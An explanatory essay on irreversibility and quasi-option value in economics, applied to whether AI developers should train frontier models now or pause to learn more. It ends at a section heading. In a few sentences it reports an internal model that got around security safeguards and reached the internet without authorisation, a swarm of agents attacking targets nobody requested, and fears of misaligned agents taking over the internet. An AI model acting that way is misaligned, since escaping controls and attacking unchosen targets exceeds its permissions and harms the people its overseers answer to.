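# Irreversibility and the value of waiting for information in preventing AI catastrophe

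## The decision: train now, or wait and learn

In economics, a decision is irreversible if it removes later options. The usual example is clearing an old forest, because an owner who clears it this year cannot decide next year to keep it. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when a decision is irreversible and the decision-maker expects to know more later, waiting has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Environmental economists have used the result ever since. More recently, economists, AI developers and their critics have argued over a version of the same problem, which is whether to train AI systems more capable than any that exist or to wait and learn more first.

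A developer can start training its next system now or wait some months or years, and a government faces the same choice when it decides whether to permit the training. Neither knows how dangerous the system will be. It may speed up medicine and science, but it may also cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any other disaster after which people no longer decide their own future. This could happen because someone used the system as a weapon or because its operators lost control of it. Waiting is a middle course between training now and never training, since the developer can still go ahead later. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose to wait in November 2026, when it put off pretraining its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data) until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI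 guardrails*.

Frontier training means training a system more capable than any that exists, and deployment means putting a trained system to use, for customers or inside the company that built it. A developer can hold back either. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), a report from a Ukrainian news agency, Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, suspended public releases of new ones, and set a 14-day wait before it uses any new frontier model to help build the next. Some of the danger begins before release, so keeping a system inside the company does not remove it all. Lotz describes an internal model at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation.

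### Expected value and the value of information

Economists compare gambles by their expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, B the benefit if the system turns out well and L the loss if it does not. The expected value of training now is (1 − p)B − pL. If p is 1 in 100, training now beats never training only when the loss is less than 99 times the benefit. Nobody has a set of past cases from which to estimate p, and people disagree widely about its value and about whether it is fixed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a system, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as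 a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

Discounting means counting a later gain for less than the same gain today. At 3 percent a year, a benefit of 100 counts as about 97 if it arrives one year late and about 23 if it arrives fifty years late. A high rate increases the loss from each year of delay, but it also reduces the weight given to the distant future that a catastrophe would destroy. The choice of rate can therefore favor either training now or waiting.

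The value of information is the expected gain from being able to choose after learning something rather than before. Suppose a woman is considering a used car priced at $6,000. Three in four cars of this model are sound and worth $8,000 to her. The rest have a failing gearbox and are worth $2,000. If she buys without a check, her expected gain is $500. If a mechanic can tell her which kind it is, she buys the car only if it is sound, and her expected gain rises to $1,500. The mechanic's report is therefore worth up to $1,000 to her before she hears it.

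That value disappears if no finding would change her mind. If the car were worth $6,500 even with the bad gearbox, she would buy it whatever the report said. The value also disappears if the seller offers a full refund at any time, since she could buy the car, drive it until she knew, and return it if the gearbox slipped. The inspection is valuable because she has to choose once and live with the result. But the mechanic may need a week, and going without a car for that week is a loss, so waiting for the report makes sense only if that loss is smaller than the report's value.

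Economists define quasi-option value as the value of waiting and learning minus the value of waiting and learning nothing. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* explains that delay can improve a decision only if further information can resolve the ignorance, a condition that matters a great deal for AI. How much delay then improves the decision is an empirical question.

### Irreversible choices and irreversible consequences

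The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that every action is irreversible in a loose sense, because nobody can change the fact that it happened. The OECD definition is also broad, and covers any decision that commits resources or generates costs that can't be recovered. Training and delay are both irreversible under either definition, so a narrower one is needed to distinguish them, in which a choice is irreversible if it removes later options.

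Suppose a government delays the training of an AI system for a year. Some people die that year of diseases the system might have helped to cure. That loss is permanent, but at the end of the year the government can still allow the training or extend the delay. If it instead allows the training now and a catastrophe follows, the loss is also permanent, and nobody can make any further choices about AI or anything else.

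The deaths during the delay still count in full in the sum of expected values, as forgone benefits of getting AI later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. If he is right about the pace, a year's delay matters a great deal. These deaths differ from a catastrophe in where new knowledge can help. What a government learns during a year of delay comes too late for the people who died that year, but the government can use it in its next decision. It would have no such opportunity after a catastrophe.

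In practice, a delay might also close off options. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, another essay on the same forum, gives considerable weight to the chance that a pause would become a de facto ban with no end date, and compares this with existing bans, including one concerning human genomes, that governments may never lift. Such a ban would be irreversible in the narrow sense if it could not be undone, but a ban that is merely hard to repeal is less irreversible than extinction. Training often leaves many options open, because a developer can restrict access to a trained system or delete it. It removes options when the system escapes, when someone steals a copy, or when so many people depend on the system that withdrawing it is no longer practical. The likelihood of each is a factual question.

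### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The car buyer could learn from a mechanic or from a month of driving, and there are two similar ways to learn about AI. Learning by waiting means getting information that arrives with time or laboratory work, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Learning by use means getting information that arrives only if someone builds or deploys it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes the same distinction, but calls learning by use "learning by doing." Learning by use risks scaling up a dangerous technology irreversibly, while learning by waiting delays the gains. The paper also notes that the two can depend on each other, since a side effect may appear only after a technology has been in use for long enough, and neither use nor time alone would reveal it.

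Tests on existing models during a pause count as learning by waiting, because they go on whether or not anyone trains the next system. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody had a good idea of how to use the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and he compares studying their alignment (whether a system pursues what its makers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he writes, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, waiting is worthwhile now because people built and used earlier models. Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge the 2023 call premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. They wrote that in June 2026, before the incident that alarmed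 Amodei, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

A limited trial is an option between full use and no use. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies deciding whether to adopt AI, and includes a trial that teaches a firm things about its own operations that it would not learn by waiting. A firm whose trial fails loses only the cost of the trial. It is much less clear whether frontier developers can limit the damage from a trial so firmly, because the system they are testing might break out of the test.

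### What the dispute is about

Safety research during a delay may provide information about the probability of catastrophe, or it may provide protection by lowering that probability, much as a mechanic can inspect a gearbox to judge the risk of failure or replace it to reduce that risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo make the same distinction, observing that when scaling is slower, people learn about the risks and separately have more time to reduce them, through safety research or through laws and institutions that take years to build. The 1974 argument concerns information, which has value only to someone who might act on it. A developer that will train the next system whatever its tests show gains nothing from the tests, but would still benefit from protection.

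There is also disagreement about when to do safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI, notes that this research may become more productive with stronger models to work on, and that what researchers learn from today's models may lose value as capability advances. Both are reasons to pause later rather than now. But until the pause, development continues at its existing hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet.

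The other question is whether irreversibility favours delaying training or delaying the laws that would restrict it. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument seems to favour delay in general, because a decision-maker who expects better information is less willing to take an irreversible step now. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. But it is not always obvious which step is irreversible. The OECD chapter finds irreversibility on both sides of climate policy, since neither the money spent on cutting emissions nor the climate that existed before the warming can be recovered. People have also applied the argument to government. *The value of waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that regulators can keep their authority in reserve and use it when they know more.

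The simplest case for delay is that if a developer waits and the system would have been safe, the world still gets the benefits, only later, but if the developer goes ahead and the system is unsafe, there may be no correcting the mistake. Researchers also now have models worth studying during a delay. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk, and he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), thinks a year or two is far too little. He does not expect anyone to work out so soon, with high confidence, how to align AI that greatly surpasses people. He wants many years of slowdown, beginning with a pause in AI research and development as soon as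 possible.

Supporters of training now argue that delay also has victims and that its benefit is speculative. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes a company post in which OpenAI's chief executive calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and lists treatments for disease, scientific discovery and defence against cyberattacks among the gains. If a system's dangerous properties appear only once someone has built it, a year of study on weaker systems may reveal little. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that an action that looks good is probably best taken now if waiting will neither improve relevant knowledge nor make the action safer. Rivals also keep working during a delay. The forum writer StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's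 estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A cautious developer may therefore give up its lead without making the world any more cautious. The argument for delay also needs some limit, because without one it would have justified holding back the steam engine.

Few of the people involved are wholly for training now or wholly for waiting. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but still wants it to be slower. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders propose that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The length of a wait would then depend on evidence instead of a fixed schedule. Such a rule leaves open what evidence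 would be enough and how long it would take to get.

The evidence begins with the 1974 proofs and later work that found exceptions to them. Proofs establish what follows from an assumption but cannot establish that AI fits it. Economic models of AI come next, and most of them include a planner, a single decision-maker who weighs everyone's gains and losses. Some compare what we learn as time passes with what we learn from using AI, others estimate the benefits lost by waiting, and others examine what safety research achieves. Models with several decision-makers then replace the planner with rival developers and lawmakers. Forecasts and tests of AI models follow, as evidence of how much waiting is likely to reveal, and the record of developers' pauses comes last.

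## The two-period proofs of Arrow, Fisher and Henry

### Hells Canyon

Around 1970, power companies wanted a federal licence to dam the Snake River in Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America. The dam would supply cheap electricity, but nobody can restore a canyon after flooding it. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, compared the value of the two uses. By the usual method, the dam was worth far more. The most profitable design, High Mountain Sheep, would bring benefits of about $2.9 million a year, while the fishing and hunting in the undammed canyon came to about $900,000 in the first year.

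The three economists objected that both figures would change. A dam's benefit is the money it saves compared with the next cheapest source of power, and that saving shrinks as newer power stations become more efficient. The canyon's benefit grows because a larger, richer population wants more wilderness and no more can be made. In one representative case, they assumed that the value of recreation would at first grow by about 15 percent a year and discounted it at 9 percent, so for roughly twenty years each year's benefit had a higher present value than the last. On those assumptions, the canyon was worth more than the dam if its first-year benefit exceeded about $80,000. They estimated that benefit at about eleven times as much and concluded that the canyon was worth more in its natural state.

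Irreversibility mattered here because the best amount of development was falling over time, and an owner who has already built a dam cannot reduce development to match. Fisher and his colleagues thought that much of the conflict between development and preservation would vanish if builders could undo such projects. But their calculation treated the growth of each value as known. They noted only in passing that a planner who rejects the dam can still build it later if circumstances change, for instance if energy stops getting cheaper. Two years later Arrow and Fisher built a model around that possibility, in which the planner learns something before choosing again.

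### Arrow and Fisher's model

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a tract of wild land that a planner can develop now, later or not at all. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restated the model in an easy-to-follow form. In the first of two periods, the planner either develops the tract or leaves it wild. Development is permanent, so she has a choice in the second period only if she left the land wild in the first.

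She knows what each use would yield in the first period but not in the second, perhaps because the forest contains a plant that might prove to be a useful medicine. D₁ and W₁ are the first-period benefits of developed and wild land, and D₂ and W₂ are the second-period benefits. E[ ] is the expected value, and max( ) is the larger of two numbers.

If she develops now, the tract is worth

D₁ + E[D₂]

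and nothing she learns afterwards can change that, because she has no choice left to make.

Suppose instead that she leaves the land wild but learns nothing before the second period. She still has only averages to go by, so she picks the use with the better average, and the tract is worth

W₁ + max(E[W₂], E[D₂]).

If she does learn the true benefits before the second period, she can pick whichever use is better in fact. Seen from the first period, the tract is then worth

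W₁ + E[max(W₂, D₂)].

The difference between the last two amounts is the quasi-option value:

E[max(W₂, D₂)] − max(E[W₂], E[D₂]).

This difference is never negative. In every possible case, the better of the two uses yields at least as much as wild land and at least as much as developed land, so the average of the better use is at least the larger of their two averages. In other words, the expected maximum is at least the maximum expectation, which is a case of Jensen's inequality. The difference is positive whenever each use has some chance of turning out to be the better one. If wild land were certain to be worth less than developed land, learning exactly how much less would not change the choice between them, so the difference would be zero.

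Learning therefore raises the value of waiting without changing the value of developing now. The irreversibility effect, in its original form, is that a planner who expects to learn will sometimes wait when an otherwise identical planner who does not would develop, but never the reverse.

The result holds even though the research might show that the forest contains nothing of value. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that the mere prospect of better research on tropical forests is a reason to conserve more of them now, even allowing for the chance that they prove less valuable than people think. This is because a planner who waits can still develop if the news favors development, while a planner who has already developed cannot go back if the news is bad.

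The proof does not require the planner to dislike risk either. It uses only averages, so it also holds for a planner who is indifferent between a sure $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing. This distinguishes Arrow and Fisher's idea from the similarly named "option value", which Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964 for the extra amount that people might pay to keep something available when they are unsure whether they will want it. Later work traced that extra amount to risk aversion. Fisher and Hanemann add that their proof also covers planners who dislike risk, provided that benefits are measured in utility (how much an outcome matters to the planner) instead of money.

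Arrow and Fisher's conclusion allows for some irreversible development. They wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of development, which the planner then weighs against costs "in the usual way". Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, compare the quasi-option value to a tax on development. A planner who ignores the chance to learn and compares averages would still make the right decision if she faced a tax of that size on developing now. When the first-period gain is large enough, she should pay the tax and develop.

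Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper estimates the quasi-option value of preserving a perennial wild relative of corn that resists several major corn viruses. Researchers had found the plant while searching a remote mountain range in Mexico, and clearing the area before then would have destroyed it. In a partly hypothetical calculation, Fisher and Hanemann gave preservation a one-in-four chance of producing any benefit, with a best case of $6.8 billion from cheaper corn. Development had a 90 percent chance of some benefit, up to $7 billion. The expected second-period benefit was $3.1 billion for development and less than $0.8 billion for preservation. The quasi-option value was still $328 million. A planner who ignored learning would develop for any first-period gain, but one who accounts for it should develop at once only if that gain exceeds $328 million.

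Development's higher benefits in the second period are not enough to justify clearing the land in the first, because the planner can still collect them if she waits. If no better corn appears, she clears the land one period late and loses only the first period's gain.

### Henry's ring road

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris, whose planners had to choose between preserving public forests and cutting through them. Analysts often replace an unknown quantity with its average and treat the average as certain. Henry proved that this leads to irreversible decisions too often, even if the decision-maker is neutral towards risk.

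For example, suppose that building the road through the forest now saves 10 in the first period, and that the road will be worth 60 in the second. The forest, if it is still there, is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 in the second period. An analyst who uses the average, 50, finds that building now is worth 10 + 60 = 70 and that waiting is worth only 60, because the road would still be worth more than the forest in the second period. So the analyst recommends building now.

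But the forest will turn out to be worth either nothing or 100, not 50. If it is worth nothing, the planner who waited builds the road and gets 60. If it is worth 100, she keeps the forest. Waiting is worth the average of 60 and 100, which is 80, or 10 more than building now. The analyst estimated the forest's average value correctly but mistakenly used it before the planner had made a choice that would depend on the true value.

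Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, considered irreplaceable assets in general, a class that includes old forests. Economists now often call the idea the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option value. This value corrects for using averages too early. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) say that it is not a separate benefit, like the pleasure of visiting a forest, which an analyst could measure and add to the total. An analyst who works through the decision properly, as in the second calculation above, has already included it and should not add it again.

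### Training now or waiting: a worked example

The same arithmetic applies to the decision about frontier training. Suppose a planner thinks the next AI system has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous. If she trains it now, the world gains 110 (in arbitrary units) if it is safe and loses 500 if it is dangerous. If she waits one period, the gain from a safe system falls to 100, because people go without it in the meantime, and the loss from a dangerous one is still 500. Never training it is worth 0. Suppose also that one period of research will reveal for certain which kind of system it is.

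| Choice | If safe (0.9) | If dangerous (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train now | 110 | −500 | 49 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then train | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 100 | 0 | 90 |

Training now is worth 0.9 × 110 − 0.1 × 500, or 49. A planner who waits without learning whether the system is safe still trains later, since 40 is better than 0, but loses some of the benefit. A planner who waits and learns trains only if the system is safe.

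The quasi-option value is 90 − 40 = 50, the expected loss that learning lets her avoid (a one-in-ten chance of losing 500). The postponement value is 40 − 49 = −9, the expected loss from delay without learning (a nine-in-ten chance of losing 10). The real option value is their sum, 41, which is also how much more waiting to learn is worth than training now. A planner who made the mistake Henry describes would compare an expected gain of 49 from training now with 40 from waiting, and train.

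The answer depends on the probability of danger p, the loss L, and the benefit c forgone by waiting. Waiting and learning beats training now when pL is greater than (1 − p)c. In the example, pL is 50 and (1 − p)c is 9. Fisher and Hanemann derive the same rule for a land problem, where immediate development is justified only if the first-period gain exceeds the expected loss in the bad case.

The rule includes only the part of a safe system's benefit that waiting forfeits, not the full benefit, which is 110 in the example. If a safe system were worth 1,100 and waiting forfeited the same 10, the advantage of waiting would still be 41. To justify training now, a supporter who says that AI will bring enormous benefits must therefore also show that delay loses a large part of them. If waiting forfeited 100 of the 1,100, training now would be worth 940 and waiting to learn only 900.

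The choice also depends on p, the probability of danger. With a loss of 500 and a delay cost of 10, training now and waiting are equally good when p is 1 in 51, or just under 2 percent. Someone who thinks p is 1 in 100 should therefore train now, and someone who thinks it is 1 in 10 should wait, even if both accept every step of Arrow and Fisher's proof.

### A conditional value of information

If the planner can buy the research result at the start, before she has decided whether to wait, she should pay at most 41 for it. Without the research, her best choice is to train now, which is worth 49. With it, her best choice is to wait, which is worth 90. The 50 is the most she should pay only if she has already committed to waiting, because her alternative is then to wait without the research, which is worth 40.

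Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the Arrow-Fisher-Henry option value, also called quasi-option value, is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole and never less than it. Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a conditional value of information, the value of learning given that the planner has not yet done anything irreversible. Here it exceeds the unconditional value by 9.

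The gap between them can be much wider. If waiting costs 60 instead of 10, a safe system trained later is worth only 50. Training now is still worth 49, while waiting to learn is worth 45, so she should train at once. The research is then worth nothing to her, because she won't wait for it. Yet the quasi-option value is 45, because learning would raise the value of waiting from 0 to 45. If she waited without learning, she would end up not training, since the expected value of training later has fallen to −5.

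Fisher and Hanemann think A. Myrick Freeman, another environmental economist, overlooked this when he argued in 1984 that quasi-option value need not be positive. In their view, he confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. In this last example, the quasi-option value is 45 and the net benefit of waiting is −4.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck derived a different measure from the theory of business investment. A company that can build a factory now or next year holds something like a financial option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price without having to. Building the factory uses up the option, and the company must count that loss "as part of the cost of the investment", as the OECD chapter quotes them. Their 1994 book starts with investments that have three features, according to the CGO's *Regulatory real options*: the investor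 cannot recover all the money, does not know the future rewards, and has some choice over when to invest.

Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the difference in value between two situations. In the first, the planner can act now, or wait, learn and then choose. In the second, she must act now or never. These are worth 90 and 49 in the original example, so the option value is 41. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, claimed that this was equivalent to the value in his work with Arrow. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out errors in his proof. They split Dixit and Pindyck's value into the value of the information and the value of postponement alone, which are 50 and −9 in the example. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck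 and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, worked out when the two measures coincide. On Mensink and Requate's decomposition, this happens when the value of postponement alone is zero.

The two parts add up to Dixit and Pindyck's value only when training now beats never training and waiting to learn beats both. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) gives the general relationship. In the case where waiting cost 60, the two parts are 45 and −49, which sum to −4, but Dixit and Pindyck's value is 0. Being able to wait cannot make the planner worse off, because she does not have to wait.

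Traeger also shows how each measure changes the ordinary rule that a project should go ahead if its expected net value is positive. With Dixit and Pindyck's measure, a planner should postpone whenever the option value is above zero. With the quasi-option value, she should postpone when acting now is worth less than the quasi-option value plus what she would gain by acting later even if she learned nothing, which Traeger calls the simple option value. Suppose a safe system is worth 150 if trained now and 140 if trained later, and everything else is as in the first example. Training now is worth 85, the quasi-option value is 50 and the simple option value is 76. The planner should wait, because waiting to learn is worth 50 + 76 = 126. Comparing 85 with the quasi-option value alone would wrongly lead her to train now.

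In the debate over AI, the benefits forgone during a pause count toward the postponement value, and what researchers would learn counts toward the quasi-option value. An advocate of delay who quotes only the quasi-option value of 50 leaves out the people who go without the technology, while an opponent who quotes only the postponement value of −9 assumes that nobody will learn anything.

### What the proof needs

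Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that, under the conditions of their proofs, the chance to learn never weakens the case for waiting, whatever the probabilities and however large the stakes. No proof could show how much it strengthens the case, because that depends on facts about the forest or the AI system in question. Later estimates of the effect in environmental policy vary widely. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which quasi-option value justified keeping more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to other countries. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. Their answers implied that they wanted compensation for giving up a year's chance to learn equal to more than three quarters of what they would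 pay for the improvement.

The proof also cannot establish that AI meets its conditions. One condition is a single decision-maker, such as the sole owner of a forest. In the example, not training avoids the loss of 500 only if nobody else trains the same system while the planner waits.

Another is that the later decision responds to what the planner learns. The difference between 40 and 90 comes entirely from the one case in ten in which she discovers the danger and does not train. A developer that waits but would train whatever it learned gets only 40, less than it would get by training now. If the pause became a permanent ban, waiting would be worth 0.

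The planner in the proof also learns for free, whereas real research costs money. Fisher and Hanemann accept that a planner should not pay more for information than its expected value. In the example, she could spend up to 41 on safety research before training now became the better choice. She also learns the whole truth, which she could not learn from any real test of an AI system. Graham-Tomasi's more general treatment allows partial information and shows that a more informative signal is worth at least as much as a less informative one. An imperfect test would therefore be worth between 0 and 50 to a planner who has already decided to wait.

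Finally, the proof covers only learning by waiting, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, showed that the conclusion changes if people can learn only by developing. Fisher and Hanemann agree. A company, for example, has to drill wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. But they argue that most disputes over wild land are different, since biologists can find out whether a plant has medicinal uses without developing the land.

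Even when learning requires development, a little may be enough. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything. In that case a few exploratory wells are justified, but a full oil field is not. If each further bit of development reveals something new, the best amount may be larger. Fisher and Hanemann treat how much must be built before the important facts emerge as an empirical question, and the same is true for AI.

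The original proof does not cover these intermediate amounts. Fisher and Hanemann prove the irreversibility effect for a choice between developing the whole tract and developing none of it. Their model reduces to that choice because benefits rise in proportion to the area developed. An AI developer can choose how large a system to train as well as when to train it, and Hanemann found that some of his conclusions about option value need modifying when a planner can choose any level between none and all.

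## Later theory: when better information does not favour caution

Unlike the decision in Arrow and Fisher's proof, most irreversible decisions are about how much to do, such as how many acres of farmland to pave or how much carbon dioxide to let industries emit. Economists after 1974 found that a planner who expects better information will not always do less of the irreversible thing today. Graham-Tomasi, who surveyed the later work, notes that in a general model the tax on development that Fisher and Hanemann described can be negative. In that case, a planner who ignored learning would develop too little.

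Better information never makes the planner worse off, since she can ignore it. But it can be valuable without making her more cautious today.

### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out what the effect depends on. In his model, a planner chooses x₁ today, sees a signal, such as the result of a study, and then chooses x₂. Her payoff depends on both choices and on some fact about the world that she doesn't know for certain when she chooses x₁. Epstein compared two planners who start with the same beliefs and differ only in how much the signal will reveal.

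He took his definition of "more informative" from the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever her aims and options, does at least as well with it. Equivalently, a more informative signal spreads the planner's possible later beliefs more widely around her present one. If she puts the chance of some event at 30 percent, a weak study might leave her at 25 or 35 percent, a stronger one at 10 or 50, and a perfect one at 0 or 100. Her expected later belief is 30 percent in each case, because a planner who expected her belief to rise would already have raised it.

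Let π be her belief after the signal, and let J(x₁, π) be the most she can then expect, given what she did earlier. The marginal value of x₁, written Jₓ(x₁, π), is how much one more unit of x₁ would add. Today she raises x₁ until its marginal value, averaged over all the beliefs she might come to hold, is zero:

E[Jₓ(x₁, π)] = 0.

By Epstein's theorem, a more informative signal leads the planner to choose more x₁ if Jₓ is convex in π (bends upward) and less if it is concave. If it is neither, the direction depends on the particular signals. The average of two points on a convex curve lies above the curve, and the gap grows as the points move apart. A better signal moves her possible beliefs apart, so it raises the average marginal value of x₁ when Jₓ is convex.

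In Epstein's example, a planner can turn any part of a tract of farmland into highway, now or later, but cannot turn highway back into farmland. Here x₁ is the land she leaves unpaved today. Suppose an acre will later be worth 100 more as farmland than as highway if food becomes scarce, and 60 less if it does not. She puts the chance of scarcity at 30 percent. If the acre is still unpaved when the study comes out, she will pave it unless her estimate has risen above 37.5 percent, at which the two uses have equal expected value.

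| Study | Her belief afterwards | Expected gain from still having the acre |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0 |
| Weak | 25% or 35% | 0 |
| Stronger | 10% or 50% | 10 |
| Perfect | 0% or 100% | 30 |

The gain is zero until her belief reaches 37.5 percent, then rises in a straight line. It is therefore convex in her belief, so a planner who expects a better study leaves at least as much farmland as one who does not. The weak study would change her belief but never what she does with the acre, so it gives her no reason to keep the acre. Graham-Tomasi proves the same result for extracting exhaustible and renewable resources over many periods. He also finds that the effect disappears if all the possible findings would be good news, or if all would be bad.

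Like Arrow and Fisher, Epstein found that the effect always holds when the first step is all-or-nothing and completely settles the later choice. He thought the result trivial to derive and included it for comparison with less extreme cases.

### Cases where the effect reverses

In one of those cases, a person divides her wealth between spending in three periods. Before deciding how much to save in the second period, she learns something about the return on those savings. Spending is irreversible because she cannot save money she has already spent, so it seems that the prospect of better information should make her spend less at first.

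Epstein found that whether she saves more depends on her relative risk aversion, γ, which measures her reluctance to gamble with a given share of her consumption. She has a reason to save more, since she will know better what to do with the money. But she also expects to manage her savings better, so she can worry less about the future and spend more now. A person with γ = 0.5 would accept an even chance of halving her consumption if the other outcome raised it by about 67 percent. With γ = 1, the other outcome would have to double it, and with γ = 2, no increase would be enough.

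If γ is below 1, better information makes her save more. If γ is exactly 1, better information makes no difference. If γ is above 1, it makes her save less, so she takes more of the irreversible step because she expects to learn.

Another case is a company that orders machines now and hires workers after it has seen a forecast of its product's price. A better forecast leads it to order fewer machines only if workers can very easily take their place. Suppose that a 10 percent increase in both machines and workers raises output by 8 percent. By Epstein's formula, the company orders fewer machines only if a 1 percent change in their cost relative to wages would shift the ratio of machines to workers by more than 5 percent. Otherwise it orders more, because machines help it respond to good news, so the irreversible investment makes the later information more useful.

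Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont (1984) turned that consideration into a general condition. In Graham-Tomasi's description, one choice preserves more options than another if it leaves at least as many choices open in the next period, and the irreversibility effect holds if better information is worth more when the planner has preserved more options. The planner with farmland meets this condition because she can act on a study only for the acres she has not paved, but the company that needs its machines does not.

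*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives a similar condition and defends the effect against some of its critics. According to the paper, the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, and Epstein's theorem covers more kinds of problem than they had thought. The effect still fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, as a person with a high γ is in Epstein's savings problem.

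### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether economic theory supports the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The three economists had in mind products such as asbestos and carbon dioxide, whose harm depends on total use over the years.

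They thought earlier models left out something important. In those models, today's decision matters later only through the options it leaves open. For the climate, the limit on those options is that countries cannot emit a negative amount of gas. They thought it rather unlikely that any country would want to. A more pressing problem is that high emissions today would force deep cuts later.

In their model, society consumes c₁ today and c₂ later. Consumption does no harm at first, but a fraction δ of today's amount remains toxic, and the later damage is x(δc₁ + c₂). Nobody knows x today, but researchers will report on it before society chooses c₂.

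Better research has two opposing effects on current consumption, c₁. Society will be able to match its later consumption to the actual danger, so it expects to be better off and can consume more now. But it will also consume a lot after good news and little after bad, which makes its future more variable. A cautious society prepares for this by consuming less now. This second effect is called the precautionary effect, and it operates even if nothing is irreversible.

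Two measures of the utility function v determine which effect is larger. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much people dislike a gamble compared with its average outcome. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much more they set aside when the future becomes riskier. A person can dislike risk without being prudent, since she may hate gambling and yet save nothing extra when her income becomes less certain. Gollier and colleagues found that better information reduces consumption today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion:

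P > 2A.

In the most common utility function, A is γ/w and P is (γ + 1)/w, where w is consumption, so the condition holds when γ is less than 1.

Their numerical example includes one case in which better information favours caution and one in which it does not. The damage per unit of exposure is either 0.8 or 1.15, with equal probability, and 90 percent of what society consumes today still counts as exposure later. The best signal they consider moves the planner's belief from 50 percent to either 70 or 30 percent. With γ = 0.5, if society cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays, consumption today falls from 10 units with no signal to less than 2 with the best one. Without that constraint, it falls by less. With γ = 2 and no constraint, the same equations give about 2.9 units with no signal and about 4.0 with the best one, so the prospect of learning leads society to use more of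 a possibly toxic product.

Adding the constraint to the case with γ = 2 makes irreversibility and precaution work in opposite directions, and consumption falls slightly at some levels of information and rises at others. When P is greater than 2A, both effects favour consuming less.

It is hard to say which case describes real people. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and note that it would need to be around 30 to explain why shares have paid so much more than bonds. Many climate models set it at 1, where learning has no effect unless the constraint matters. Gollier and colleagues suggest this may be why William Nordhaus and others found that learning made little difference to the best climate policy, a result that people then used to support modest cuts in emissions.

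The condition is also less general than it looks, because it settles the question only if the risk is small, the damage can take only two values, or the utility function belongs to one convenient family. For any utility function outside that family, better information provably reduces consumption for some risks and increases it for others. In a separate article, *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich add another possible reason for caution, ambiguity aversion, which is a dislike of gambles whose odds nobody knows. They also warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence and that governments can misuse the precautionary principle as a cover for protectionism.

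### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

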